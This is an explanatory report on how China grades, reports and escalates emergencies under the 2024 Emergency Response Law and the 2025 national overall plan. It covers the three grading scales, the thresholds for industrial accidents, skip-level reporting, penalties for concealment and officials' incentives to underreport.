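# Central and local authority to escalate emergencies in China

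## How China organises emergency response

China's Emergency Response Law sets the general rules for how governments, from county to national level, deal with natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public order. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, adopted the law in 2007 and revised it in 2024. The current text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), requires the county where an emergency happens to respond first. Higher governments step in as the harm grows or spreads.

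A county government is initially responsible for making decisions, reporting the incident and speaking to the public. Article 17 requires it to take immediate measures, organise the rescue and report at once to the government above it. The provincial government has to judge whether the incident has become too much for the county or city handling it. Officials in Beijing have to decide whether it is serious enough to involve national leaders, and which ministry or headquarters should run the response. Under the national overall emergency plan of February 2025, which Xinhua published as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, local authorities release the first brief facts. Once the centre handles an incident, either a national headquarters releases information, or the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department does so together with the lead department.

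### Levels of government and the two lines of authority

China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, cities, counties and townships. The State Council, China's cabinet, refers to these levels in its emergency planning, as in *国务院关于印发“十四五”国家应急体系规划的通知* (2021). A "city" here is a large administrative area that usually contains both urban districts and rural counties. Townships and urban subdistricts must assign staff to emergency work, but responsibility for managing an incident starts at the county level.

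A Communist Party committee works alongside the government at each level, and its secretary ranks above the county head, mayor or governor. Article 19 of the law requires each local government to set up a command body (应急指挥机构) that includes the head of the government, the heads of the relevant departments and officers from the fire service, the army and the armed police. The 2025 plan, by contrast, puts the Party and government chiefs jointly at the head of that body and makes both answerable for the response. The Party secretary may therefore have to agree to a decision that the law appears to leave to the mayor.

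A local bureau also answers to two authorities. A county health bureau, for example, belongs both to the county government and to a health system that runs up through the city and province to the National Health Commission in Beijing. Chinese officials call the ministry's chain a "line" (条) and the local government a "block" (块). Under Article 21, higher departments guide and assist lower governments and their departments, which is a weaker power than command. The national plan on work-safety accidents, *国家安全生产事故灾难应急预案*, combines lines and blocks at the scene of an industrial accident, but the local government leads and commands, and the departments cooperate closely with it.

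Suppose a county health bureau learns of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. Under Article 39 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007), the bureau had to inform the other departments of its own government, and local governments had to inform the governments above them. Article 61 of the 2024 text also requires the bureau to report to the department above it. The general law now gives the bureau a way to report upward without going through the county's leaders. It is less certain how freely officials would do so against those leaders' wishes, since the bureau still works for them every day.

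### The four kinds of incident and territorial management

Article 2 defines an emergency incident (突发事件) as a sudden event that causes, or may cause, serious social harm and needs emergency measures. The words "may cause" bring a threatened harm within the law before anyone is hurt. Incidents come in four kinds, and the 2025 plan gives examples of each:

- Natural disasters include floods, droughts, earthquakes and forest fires.
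- Accident disasters include industrial and transport accidents, nuclear accidents and pollution, and also cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents.
- Public health incidents include epidemics, unexplained illness in groups of people, mass poisonings, unsafe food or drugs, and animal disease.
- Social safety incidents include crime, terrorism, mass protests, ethnic and religious incidents, and financial shocks.

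The first three kinds share a scale of four grades, from general to especially major, while separate rules grade social safety incidents.

The kind of incident largely determines which central department coordinates the response. Xinhua's text of the plan assigns public health emergencies to the National Health Commission, major social safety incidents to the Ministry of Public Security, and work-safety accidents and natural disasters to the Ministry of Emergency Management. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment handles pollution, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles network and information security. Some incidents fall under more than one department. An explosion at a chemical plant that poisons a river, for example, is both a work-safety accident and an environmental one. The plan recognises that incidents often overlap or set off others, but its only instruction for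 such cases is to analyse them concretely and coordinate the response.

Article 16 bases the system on graded responsibility and, mainly, on territorial management (属地管理), the principle that the government of the place where an incident of any kind happens is responsible for handling it first. The 2007 law already contained this principle. The principle has two main exceptions. If an incident crosses a boundary between areas, Article 18 passes responsibility to the higher government they share, or jointly to the governments one level above each area. If a law or a State Council regulation puts a central department in charge of a type of incident, that rule prevails and the local government must cooperate.

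Starting the response locally is practical because the county has people on the spot and the centre usually does not. The response to the earthquake in Dingri county, Tibet, on 7 January 2025 shows this arrangement at its best. *筑牢安全防线 守护万家灯火* (Liu and Wang), an admiring account in the official press, reports that rescue aircraft were over the area ten minutes after the magnitude 6.8 shock, troops and firefighters were at work within half an hour, and the first relief supplies from the centre arrived the same night. But an earthquake is an easy test of the system, because seismometers record it and no county official has to decide whether to tell Beijing. The response to a new disease or a hidden industrial fault depends far more on the judgement and candour of whoever sees it first.

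### How laws and plans fit together

The Emergency Response Law is a general statute, and more specific laws take precedence over it. Under Article 2, if the Law on the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases or a similar statute has a rule for a public health emergency, that rule applies. The Emergency Response Law applies where those statutes have no rule.

Emergency plans (应急预案) rank below statutes. Statutes create powers and duties, and plans set out who convenes the headquarters, what triggers each step and what each department does. The General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《突发事件应急预案管理办法》的通知* (2024) sets the rules for plans. Reviewers must check each draft plan against the law and higher-level plans, so a plan is unlikely to grant a power that no statute provides.

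| Document | Who approves it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | NPC Standing Committee | General powers and duties for all four kinds of incident |
| Sector laws, such as the infectious diseases law | NPC Standing Committee | One field, with priority over the general law |
| National overall plan | Party Central Committee and State Council | The whole system, from prevention to recovery |
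| National special plans | State Council | One or more types of incident that involve several departments |
| National departmental plans | The ministry concerned | The ministry's own field |

Provinces, cities and counties have the same three layers of plans as the national government. National special and departmental plans focus mainly on principles, grading standards and the central response, while city and county plans must cover warning people, controlling the scene and organising the first rescue. Departments must rehearse special and departmental plans at least once every three years.

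The national plan for public health emergencies, *国家突发公共卫生事件应急预案* (2006), is an older special plan that illustrates the order of authority. It cites as its basis the infectious diseases law and other statutes, then State Council regulations, then the overall plan. An official facing an outbreak would have needed several of these documents at once, and would often have consulted the general law last.

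### From SARS to the revision of 2024

China's emergency response system grew out of the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), and a later epidemic forced its revision. SARS convinced policymakers that they needed standing rules for public emergencies, as Caixin's *In Depth* (2020) recounts. The State Council adopted the first overall plan in 2005 and published it in January 2006. It also created an emergency response office with authority to coordinate how the government identifies, prevents and responds to emergencies, according to *State Council Circular Establishes Emergency Response Office*, a notice from the CECC, a United States commission that monitors China. The Emergency Response Law followed in August 2007.

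In 2018 the Party centre restructured emergency administration. An official interviewed for the Ministry of Emergency Management's *文字解读《突发事件应急预案管理办法》* (2024) describes the restructuring as systematic and says the new ministry took over coordinating and guiding emergency plans from the State Council's General Office. The law was not changed, so it still described the older institutions when Covid-19 appeared at the end of 2019.

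The outbreak in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, made that mismatch a problem for lawmakers. According to the National Health Commission (2020), Shen Chunyao, who directed the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, said the epidemic had exposed problems in legislation. On 17 April 2020 the legislature's leaders adopted a special programme of public health legislation. NPC Observer's *Translation* (2020) lists 17 projects for 2020 and 2021, including the Emergency Response Law.

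Zhou Hongyu, an NPC delegate and a senior member of Hubei's provincial legislature, told colleagues that late disclosure and ill-defined government roles had hindered the province's first response. He wanted local governments to have more power to report fast-moving emergencies. Other experts complained that some local governments had exceeded their legal powers when they confined people to their homes. One expert told Caixin that a preliminary draft from the Ministry of Emergency Management faced a complex approval process because much of it concerned relations between central and local government and between ministries. At least 20 departments had to comment before it could proceed.

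On 20 December 2021, Tang Yijun, then minister of justice, presented the draft revision of the Emergency Response Law. His explanation, *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明* (Tang (唐), 2024), later printed in the legislature's gazette, set out six faults that the government saw in the existing arrangements. First, the system of leadership and management no longer fitted the institutional reforms or the needs of the work. Second, incomplete rules on reporting and publishing information had made information slower and less accurate as it passed between higher and lower levels. The other four were inadequate supplies and support, limited capacity, too little use of volunteers and other social forces, and unclear protection for the rights of organisations and individuals.

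In his list, Tang confirmed the main points of the outside criticism, but in much milder terms. He named no city or official, and he credited the old law with helping to defeat the epidemic. The draft's remedies were more pointed. It provided for direct online reporting and barred officials from telling others to delay, falsify or conceal a report. The drafters also added limits on movement and the closed management of areas to the list of lawful emergency measures, which may not have been what critics of the lockdowns intended.

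The second reading came in December 2023, two years after the first. Legislators were still adjusting the balance between central and local authority in June 2024, when the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee accepted a request to give local governments some discretion over response levels, which set the intensity of government action once a plan is activated. Central authorities set the standards for those levels, and local governments fix the levels in their own plans. The Standing Committee passed the revision on 28 June 2024, and it took effect on 1 November. Changhao (2024), in the *June 2024* issue of a newsletter on the Chinese legislature, counts the revision among the three projects most crucial to the aims of the 2020 programme and notes that changes prompted by Covid-19 now apply to every kind of emergency.

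### The Party centre and the State Council

A new overall plan completed the overhaul in February 2025. The State Council alone issued its predecessor, the 2005 plan, which made the State Council the highest organ in emergency management, according to Xinhua's *China issues emergency response plan* (2006). The Party Central Committee and the State Council issued the 2025 plan jointly. Under it, they decide together on the response to especially major incidents, and both must approve any new national command body. Such a body must also refer important requests from local authorities to both.

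Under the law, by contrast, the State Council, led by the premier, still studies and decides the response to especially major incidents (Article 19) and still draws up the overall plan (Article 26). Taken alone, those articles would make the premier's cabinet the final decision-maker. But Article 4 places all emergency work under the leadership of the Party, and the general provisions of the 2007 law had no such article. The likeliest reading of the law and the plan together is that the State Council holds the legal power to act but does not decide alone on the gravest incidents.

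The Party's authority predates 2025. The Party centre was already redesigning the whole system in 2018, and the General Office's rules of January 2024 required joint approval of the overall plan a year before the new one appeared. The same rules require each local overall plan to be issued in the names of the local Party committee and government. The written change is that the main public plan now names the Party centre as a decision-maker, whereas the old one named the State Council as the highest organ.

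The government still does much of the detailed work. The State Council approves special plans without the Party centre's signature, and in June 2026 it released its own programme for modernising the emergency response system through 2030, as Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) reported. So when a county or province cannot contain an incident, a message to the ministry or the cabinet may start the national response, but the largest decisions also need the Party centre.

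## How an incident is graded

Under the overall plan, the Party centre and the State Council decide the response to an "especially major" incident. That label belongs to one of three official scales, each with four steps. Even official plans sometimes confuse the scales.

### Three scales with four steps

The incident grade describes how serious an incident is. The warning level is the colour of a public alert, which an authority can issue before an incident happens. The response level sets how strongly the government acts. The NPC Standing Committee's 2024 law covers all three in separate articles, and the overall plan adds some detail on who applies them.

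| | Incident grade (Article 3) | Warning level (Article 63) | Response level (Article 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, lowest to highest | General, larger, major, especially major | Blue, yellow, orange, red | IV, III, II, I |
| Main factors | Social harm and extent | Urgency, likely course and possible harm | Nature of the incident, possible harm and extent |
| Who sets the standard | The State Council or a department it names | The same | The same, after which governments and departments fix the levels in their own plans |
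| Who applies it | Whoever makes the "initial judgement" | A local government, or a department or command body it authorises | The Party committee, government or department that activates its plan |

During a warning period, Article 66 requires local governments to have officials and experts forecast the grade of the incident that may follow. Once an incident has happened, command depends on an initial judgement (初判) of its grade, but Xinhua's text of the overall plan does not name the official or body that makes this judgement.

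Two of the scales moved separately on 23 June 2024. Xinhua's *China raises emergency response to rainstorms* (2024) reports that the China Meteorological Administration raised its rainstorm response from level III to level II, while its forecasting centre, the National Meteorological Center, renewed an orange alert, the second-highest colour. The administration raised its level because of forecasts of another week of downpours along the middle and lower Yangtze, whereas the alert covered eleven provinces and regions until the following afternoon. Neither decision graded an incident, since nobody yet knew what damage the rain would do.

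The gap between two scales can be much wider. A Tsinghua University Press textbook on emergency law opens with the flood in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, in July 2021. The city's weather bureau issued a red rainstorm warning at 21:59 on 19 July, and its director signed at least three more the next morning. Henan's flood headquarters raised its response from level II to level I at 03:00 on 21 July, 29 hours after the first red warning and three hours after the end of the rainfall period in the textbook's account. Different bodies made these decisions, and a red warning did not automatically trigger a level I response. Zhengzhou then cut its own flood response from level I to level III on 22 July and to level IV on 23 July, but lowering the response level does not lower the incident grade, which depends on the harm done.

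Some of the confusion comes from the documents themselves. A grading standard for environmental incidents (*突发环境事件分级标准*), posted by a local government in 2024, labels an especially major incident "level I", the same label as the highest response. A 2008 plan from Wujin, a district of Changzhou, has a list of larger and general incidents in which the entry for weather disasters gives level III and level IV warnings instead of any measure of damage.

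### Thresholds for an industrial accident

The State Council's 2007 regulation on reporting and investigating production-safety accidents, *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*, sets the clearest numerical thresholds. It grades accidents by deaths, serious injuries and direct economic losses, and specifies which level of government investigates each grade.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct losses (yuan) | Who investigates |
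|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council, or a department it authorises |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million | Province |
| Larger | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million | City |
| General | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million | County |

An accident needs to reach only one threshold to move up a grade, because the regulation joins the three measures with "or". Serious injuries include acute industrial poisoning. In the regulation, 以上 ("or above") includes the number itself and 以下 ("or below") excludes it, so an accident that kills thirty people is graded especially major.

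If an explosion at a chemical plant kills nine people, seriously injures 30 and causes direct losses of 40 million yuan, it is a "larger" accident on all three measures. The city government investigates, and the report has to go only as far as the provincial work-safety authorities. If one of the injured dies on the twelfth day, the death toll reaches ten and the accident becomes "major". The report must then go to the national authorities, who must inform the State Council at once, and the provincial government may set up a new investigation to replace the city's.

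Under Article 13, officials must report changes in the casualty count for 30 days after an accident, or seven days after a fire or road accident. Article 20 sets the same time limits for moving an investigation to a higher government when a new count changes the grade. If the tenth death came on the thirty-first day, it would not by itself move the case to the province, although a higher government may always take over an investigation when it thinks this necessary.

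The death count affects the fine as well as the investigation. In the 2007 text, the fine for a company responsible for the accident rises from 200,000–500,000 yuan to 500,000–2 million yuan when the count reaches ten, unless another law sets a different amount. The company and its city government therefore both have reason to hope that the count stays below ten.

Few accidents reach the higher grades. 环球网's *2025年我国重特大事故为个位数 今年将深化重点行业领域全链条专项整治* (2026) reports that China had no especially major production accident in 2025 and fewer than ten major ones. Even at 29 deaths each, the major accidents would have killed at most 261 people, yet annual deaths from all production accidents did not fall below 20,000 until 2024. The scale grades each accident separately, so most of these deaths probably occur in accidents that cities and counties investigate.

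### Why counts of damage come late

A superior can check afterwards whether a threshold based on deaths or losses was met, and a local official has less room to argue that ten deaths are a minor matter. A fixed scale also helps keep small accidents from drawing expensive responses, in line with Article 10 of the Emergency Response Law, which requires measures to match the harm an incident may cause.

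Grades based on harm can lag behind an incident because officials can count harm only after it has happened. After a single explosion, the delay may be a few hours, or a few weeks while patients are in hospital. If the danger is growing, the delay can leave the grade a full level too low. For example, a contaminated product might kill its victims a week after exposure, with the number of fatal exposures doubling every three days. By the time the third victim died, about 15 people would already have had a fatal exposure (3 × 2^(7/3)). An official applying the accident thresholds would grade the incident "larger", although enough people to make it "major" were already certain to die. Ten days after the third death, the toll would reach 30.

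Standards in some other fields partly avoid the problem by using something officials can observe sooner. The Wujin plan allowed an initial judgement of "larger" for an earthquake of magnitude 4.0 to 5.0 in a densely populated area, before anyone had counted casualties. It graded disease outbreaks by how they spread. A cluster of unexplained illness within one county was a "larger" incident. It became "major" when it spread beyond the county, and "especially major" when it involved several provinces and showed signs of spreading further. The grade could rise without any deaths, but only after the disease had crossed a county or provincial boundary.

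Unfamiliar dangers are harder to grade because nobody may know which sign to watch for. Tang Jun argues in *社会公共安全风险防控机制* (*Chinese Public Administration*, 2018) that new risks are uncertain and need a process that identifies, analyses and then grades them. A fixed threshold depends on somebody having already done the first two steps. Song Hualin, a law professor at Nankai University, examines how agencies classify risks in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化* (2025). He accepts that legislatures will use open-ended concepts and leave the detailed standards to agencies, but lists the limits of the chosen indicators among the main problems. Although he writes about risk regulation in general, incident grading can have the same problem, because a standard based on deaths and economic losses can give a low grade to an incident whose main danger is of another kind.

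A near miss may cause no deaths or losses, so officials may have no grade to give it even when they learn of it. Article 44 of the accident regulation still allows the State Council or a local government to order an investigation of an accident without casualties if its social impact is very bad. The work-safety reporting rules, *生产安全事故信息报告和处置办法*, also require companies to report serious near misses (较大涉险事故) as well as completed accidents.

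The response scale is more flexible because Article 71 refers to the harm an incident may cause. A government can therefore lawfully mount a strong response to an incident that has so far done little damage. The overall plan's list of factors for national responses includes the degree of harm but omits the words "may cause". However, the plan ranks below the law, and it has two clauses for incidents that become more serious than their grade indicates.

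### The "may become major" and "decisive upgrade" clauses

The first clause, in section 3.3.1, requires officials to immediately report any incident that may develop into a major or especially major one, whatever the grading standards would otherwise require. An example would be a fire that has killed nobody but is moving towards a chemical store.

The Wujin plan of 2008 already had a similar clause at the end of its national-level standards. That clause also covered sensitive incidents and those at sensitive places or times, and it lifted the standards for both reporting and handling an incident. The 2025 clause lifts them only for reporting, so a county can alert its superiors to a small but threatening incident without passing command to them.

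The second clause, in section 3.3.2, requires authorities to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are low-probability, high-risk and unconventional (小概率、高风险、超常规), to bring the situation under control quickly. It comes directly after a sentence that requires the relevant Party committees, governments and departments to activate their plans and adjust their responses as events develop. The natural reading is that the same bodies decide on the upgrade. On that reading, a county could raise its own response to level I but could not order the province to do the same. The plan leaves the conditions and procedures for national responses to special and departmental plans.

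Neither clause contains a clear criterion for officials to apply. "May become major" could mean a one in two chance or a one in a hundred chance, and the plan does not specify what evidence an official needs or how far ahead to look. The three adjectives in the upgrade clause are also vague. "Low-probability" is especially hard to apply, because the event has already begun when the official has to decide. It presumably refers to rare kinds of event, which local officials are also least likely to recognise. Local plans do not necessarily provide clearer criteria. Under the emergency plan of Tangqiao, a subdistrict of Shanghai, staff must report an incident as soon as they know of it if it is sensitive or might become major, but they have to decide for themselves which incidents those are.

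Article 62 of the law requires local governments at county level and above to assess warning signs, consulting departments, technical staff and outside experts when necessary. If they conclude that a major or especially major incident may occur, they must report it at once. The overall plan also lets command bodies appoint expert groups, but the experts only advise and officials decide. A county may have the earliest facts about an incident but nobody who can interpret them, while specialists in the provincial capital or Beijing may not yet have heard of it.

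Higher governments can correct a low grade more simply by stepping in on their own judgement. Xiamen's work-safety plan, *厦门市生产安全事故灾难应急预案* (2021), lets the city handle larger accidents, those beyond a district's capacity, and any others it thinks it should handle directly. The city can use this power only if somebody has told it about the accident.

The vagueness matters more for upgrades than for reports. An unnecessary report takes up some of superiors' time, so a cautious official can send it anyway. An unnecessary upgrade may close workplaces, move people from their homes and embarrass the official who ordered it. Legislators recognized part of this problem. According to the June 2024 report in the NPC Standing Committee's gazette, they wanted officials to be willing to take responsibility in urgent situations, so they required anyone imposing discipline to weigh the causes and consequences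 of the incident, how officials handled it and how far they were at fault. This protects an official who makes a reasonable mistake, but only after the event and only if the superior agrees that it was reasonable. Without a clearer test, many officials will probably report early and wait for instructions before they upgrade.

### Social safety incidents

The four grades in Article 3 do not cover social safety incidents. The NPC Standing Committee's 2007 text also left them out, and the revision did not change this. Separate rules grade social safety incidents, but the overall plan does not name those rules.

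The law's warning scale also omits social safety incidents. Articles 63 and 64 provide for coloured alerts only for the other three kinds of incident. When a social safety incident has happened or is about to happen, Article 69 instead requires local governments and departments to report it to higher authorities. The response scale does cover these incidents, and Article 74 requires the government handling one to activate its response immediately. An official dealing with a riot therefore chooses a response level, but the general law provides no incident grade or warning colour for the riot.

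Older plans, such as Wujin's, set out separate grades. Under the Wujin plan, a gathering of 5,000 or more people was especially major if it seriously affected social stability. A disruptive gathering of 1,000 to 4,999 could be major, and one of 200 to 999 could be larger. An attack on a county's Party or government offices was especially major however many people took part. The list for each grade ended with a clause covering any other incident that the circumstances required officials to treat in the same way, so grading a protest involves political judgement as well as a count of participants. The figures date from 2008, and the current rules may differ.

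### When an incident fits two kinds

The overall plan requires case-by-case analysis of overlapping incidents but does not specify which grade prevails when the standards conflict. An industrial accident that causes direct losses of 30 million yuan is graded "larger", but pollution that causes the same loss is "major" under the environmental standard, whose threshold for that grade is 20 million.

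Other measures can widen the gap between the grades. If an explosion kills four workers and the chemicals it releases force a large city to stop drawing drinking water from its main source, the accident is graded "larger" and the pollution "especially major". The accident regulation does not apply to environmental pollution accidents, so it cannot be used to combine the two grades. Officials would have to keep both grades for the same incident, and the safest course would be to report according to the higher one.

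Ten deaths make an accidental industrial explosion a major incident, but the criminal-case standards in the Wujin plan made a bombing with the same toll especially major. If similar standards apply today, officials cannot settle the grade, or decide whether the Ministry of Emergency Management or the Ministry of Public Security should coordinate, until investigators know whether the blast was deliberate. They would still have to report it immediately, because even a major incident exceeds the reporting threshold.

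## Reporting an incident to higher levels

Officials in Beijing can grade an incident or raise the response to it only after they hear about it. Unless an instrument or a central agency detects it first, the news usually starts with a worker, a doctor or a passer-by and passes up through the county, city and province. The law requires a report at each step, but the people who must send it often have reasons to wait.

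### From the first witness to the State Council

Article 60 of the NPC Standing Committee's 2024 law requires any person or organisation that discovers an emergency, or abnormal signs that one may occur, to report it immediately to the local government, the department concerned or a designated specialist institution. Whoever receives the report must check it and act on it at once, or pass it to the right office. Under the 2025 plan, the public can also call 110, the police emergency number. Each county must appoint information reporters (信息报告员) in neighbourhood committees, villages and relevant workplaces.

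Article 35 also requires a firm to report emergencies that may arise on its own premises. After an accident or public health incident, Article 78 requires the firm to rescue people and control the hazard, and to report to the county government while doing so.

| Who reports | To whom | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Any person or organisation | Local government, department concerned or designated institution | 60 |
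| Firm where an accident or public health incident has happened | County government | 78 |
| Specialist institution, monitoring station or information reporter | Local government and department concerned | 61 |
| Government department, from county level up | Other departments of its own government, and the department above | 61 |
| County government | City government, or a higher one when necessary | 17 |
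| City or provincial government | The government above | 61 |

Suppose gas leaks from a chemical plant and several workers collapse. The manager evacuates the site and calls the county government, which reports to the city government. The county's emergency management bureau tells the county's health and environment bureaus and reports to its counterpart in the city. The city should therefore hear of the leak by two routes, and must then inform the province. Whether the report goes on to Beijing depends largely on the incident's grade.

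Xinhua's text of the overall plan requires local Party committees, as well as governments, to report to the Party committee and government above them. Under the plan, a report should mainly contain the time and place, the source of the information, the nature and extent of the incident, any deaths, injuries and missing people, the likely course of events and the measures already taken. Few officials could provide all of this within minutes, and the plan requires the firm to send further reports as the situation changes.

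When a local government believes that a major or especially major incident may occur, Article 62 also requires it to notify the relevant departments of the higher government, the local garrison, and any neighbouring or connected areas that could suffer harm. A city far downstream of a chemical spill would count as connected. Article 64 requires a government to notify the garrison and these areas whenever it issues a public alert.

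Article 17, which covers the county's report after an incident, has no such clause. If a county judges a river spill to be "larger" and issues no alert, it could argue that neither Article 62 nor Article 64 requires it to tell the next county. The argument would be weaker under the plan, which requires local authorities to notify the parties concerned in line with the rules.

### Skip-level and direct online reporting

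Skip-level reporting (越级上报) lets a county bypass the city and report directly to the province or the centre. Article 17 permits this "when necessary" and leaves the county to decide what counts as necessary. It does not require the city's consent. A county might skip the city when an incident is developing too fast for the normal reporting chain, or when the city is holding back the report.

The NPC Standing Committee's 2007 text already contained this permission to bypass a level, in Articles 7, 43 and 46. The current law gives it to county governments (Article 17), local governments that issue an alert (Article 64), and local governments and departments that face a social safety incident (Article 69). Article 61, which requires a department to report to the department above, contains no such permission. A county police bureau may therefore report a riot directly to the province, but the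 general law does not expressly allow a county health bureau to bypass the city when reporting an outbreak. Infectious disease law has its own reporting system for outbreaks.

Direct online reporting (网络直报) and automatic rapid reporting (自动速报) shorten the reporting chain. In direct online reporting, an official enters the report in a system that sends it straight to higher levels. In automatic rapid reporting, an instrument such as a seismometer sends the data. Articles 17, 64 and 69 make one or the other compulsory "where conditions exist", whereas skip-level reporting is always optional. Article 59 requires local information systems to connect with those of higher and lower governments, specialist institutions, monitoring stations and key enterprises, although the 2007 law did not list enterprises.

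A connected system could show a provincial official an abnormal reading from a plant before the county writes a report. But somebody has to build the system first, and the law does not define the "conditions" that make its use compulsory. An online form saves the time officials spend passing reports between offices, but the county still decides whether to report anything.

### How fast a report must travel

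The law sets no general limit in hours for reporting an incident. It requires county governments to report "immediately" (立即), and specialist institutions and information reporters to do so "promptly" (及时). Xinhua published only the main contents of the 2025 plan, and these set no limit in hours for reports either.

The 2005 plan required regions and departments to report major and especially major incidents immediately, and within four hours at the latest. When the Party centre and the State Council issued the new plan, they repealed the State Council decision that had put the old one into effect, so the four-hour limit has probably lapsed as a general national rule. It may survive in local plans that copied it. Article 61 requires local governments to report "in accordance with relevant state regulations", which allows separate or internal rules to set deadlines.

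Sector rules still set reporting deadlines in hours. Under the 2007 accident regulation, the head of a firm must report an accident to the county authorities within one hour of learning of it, and each level of the work-safety system then has two hours to pass the report up. If everyone uses the full time, a major accident reaches the national authorities seven hours after the head of the firm hears of it (1 + 2 + 2 + 2). The regulation was still in use in February 2026, when the Ministry of Emergency Management cited it at a press conference, according to GMT8 Press' *Emergency Management Department* (2026). Cyber incidents have separate deadlines.

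Seven hours is longer than the old general limit of four, so the repeal may have loosened the outer deadline for a large industrial accident. The requirement to report "immediately" should in principle prevent that, but a superior can more easily prove that a county missed a four-hour deadline than that it failed to report immediately.

### What the revision added

The 2007 law banned late (迟报), false (谎报), concealed (瞒报) and omitted (漏报) reports. The revision kept these bans and added a ban on interfering with other people's reports.

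| | 2007 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Late, false, concealed or omitted reports | Banned (Article 39) | Banned (Article 61) |
| Telling others to delay, falsify or conceal a report | No express ban | Banned (Article 61) |
| Obstructing another person's report | No express ban | Banned (Article 61) |
| What the public must report | Information on emergencies (Article 38) | Emergencies, and abnormal signs that one may occur (Article 60) |
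| Department's report to the department above | No general duty | Required (Article 61) |
| Direct online or automatic reporting | Not mentioned | Required where conditions exist (Articles 17, 64 and 69) |
| Complaints that officials failed in their duties | No special channel | Open to anyone (Article 9) |

Under the old wording, a mayor who told a county head to keep quiet could argue that he had not filed a false report himself. The new ban covers both the mayor and the county head who obeyed. The Chinese verb, 授意, covers hints as well as orders. Such instructions probably reach subordinates as hints, though a hint given by telephone is still hard to prove. The plan adds a similar ban on suppressing or obstructing urgent information.

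Hou Xiaoguang, an official at the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, said the law "further clarifies" the rules on reporting and releasing information (China Daily, *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies*, 2024). That fairly describes the four old bans, but the bans on instructing and obstructing others create new duties, mainly for people with power over whoever writes the report.

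These two bans were in the first draft of December 2021 and did not change. Other reporting rules did, as Wei's (2024) side-by-side chart of the drafts in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* shows. A department's duty to report to the department above it did not appear until the second draft, two years later. That draft also required whoever received a report from the public to check it "promptly", which the final text changed to "immediately".

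The final text of Article 9 is less definite than the drafts about who handles complaints. Both drafts gave people the right to complain to "higher-level" governments and their departments when local officials failed in their duties, but the final text refers only to the "relevant" governments and departments. A nurse who believes that her county has hidden an outbreak can probably still complain to the province, but the law does not guarantee that a higher level will handle the complaint. One advantage of the final text is that it covers any failure of duty, so it could apply to a central ministry. The drafts covered only local governments, neighbourhood and village committees, other organisations and their staff.

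Whoever receives a complaint must investigate it immediately or transfer it to the right body, tell the complainant the result, keep the complainant's details confidential and protect their lawful rights. The state must publish a single method for complaining. However, the law's list of punishable acts does not include revealing a complainant's name or retaliating against them.

### Penalties for officials and firms

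Under Article 95, when a local government or department fails in its duties, the administrative body above it orders it to correct the failure. For nine listed kinds of misconduct, the "relevant authorities" also discipline the leaders responsible and the staff directly involved. The list includes delaying, falsifying, concealing or omitting a report, telling others to delay, falsify or conceal one, and obstructing a report. Chinese administrative discipline ranges from a warning to dismissal, and under Article 102, criminal law applies to any conduct that is a crime.

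In the 2007 law, supervisory organs, which investigate officials' misconduct, could also order the correction. Wei's chart shows that both drafts kept this power but the final text dropped it. Supervisory organs may still be among the authorities that impose discipline, but only the superior administration can now order the correction under this article. If a county hid an incident, the superior administration is the city government, which may not have wanted to know about the incident either.

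An official also faces discipline for hiding or misreporting an incident only if doing so "had consequences" (造成后果). If he hides a small leak that stops by itself, Article 95 provides only for an order to correct the failure. This condition, which was already in the 2007 law, gives an official who conceals an incident a fair chance of escaping discipline. Suppose that one hidden incident in twenty grows serious enough to bring a penalty. A self-interested official will then report only if the penalty is more than twenty times as bad for him as the trouble that a report would cause. Penalizing every concealment that investigators discovered, harmful or not, would change this calculation.

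Article 96 sets fines for firms of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million in especially serious cases, for failures of prevention, preparation and rescue, but it does not mention late or concealed reports. The accident regulation partly fills this gap. Its 2007 text sets fines of 1 million to 5 million yuan for firms that conceal an accident or report it falsely. If an incident falls outside such sector rules, the general law does not fine a firm for hiding it, though the firm may have to pay damages under Article 100 if its conduct made the harm worse.

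### Why officials hold back

A report of an incident can also be evidence against the person who sends it. Article 95 punishes officials who failed to take required precautions and so allowed an emergency to happen. Under territorial management, the county that must report an accident at a plant was also responsible for inspecting that plant. Holding local leaders responsible therefore encourages them to prevent accidents, but also to play down any that happen.

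An official who reports early also risks being wrong. Article 61 requires reports to be prompt, objective and true, but he may be unable to meet all three requirements in the first hour of an unfamiliar incident. If he reports a suspected outbreak that turns out to be food poisoning, he alarms his superiors needlessly and may look incompetent, but if he waits for laboratory results, he may report too late. The law does not expressly protect mistaken reports made in good faith, although the authorities must weigh an official's fault before they discipline him.

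The people who receive the report also control the sender's career. A city's Party committee manages the leaders of its counties, and the province manages the leaders of the city. A city leader who passes on bad news from a county is also reporting a failure in his own territory, so the motive to hold back can recur at every level. If, for example, the county, the city and the province each pass on an awkward report nine times in ten, independently of one another, only about 73 per cent get through all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

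Officials have a motive to underreport even disasters that the public can see, since they can still hide how many people died, as those in Zhengzhou did after the 2021 flood.

### The evidence from death ceilings

The best statistical evidence that such incentives distort the figures comes from a programme that China started in 2004 to reduce accidental deaths. Each province received "death ceilings" for different categories of accident, and exceeding a ceiling would harm its officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp discontinuity at the ceiling in the number of deaths that provinces reported in every category, which it interprets as a sign of manipulation.

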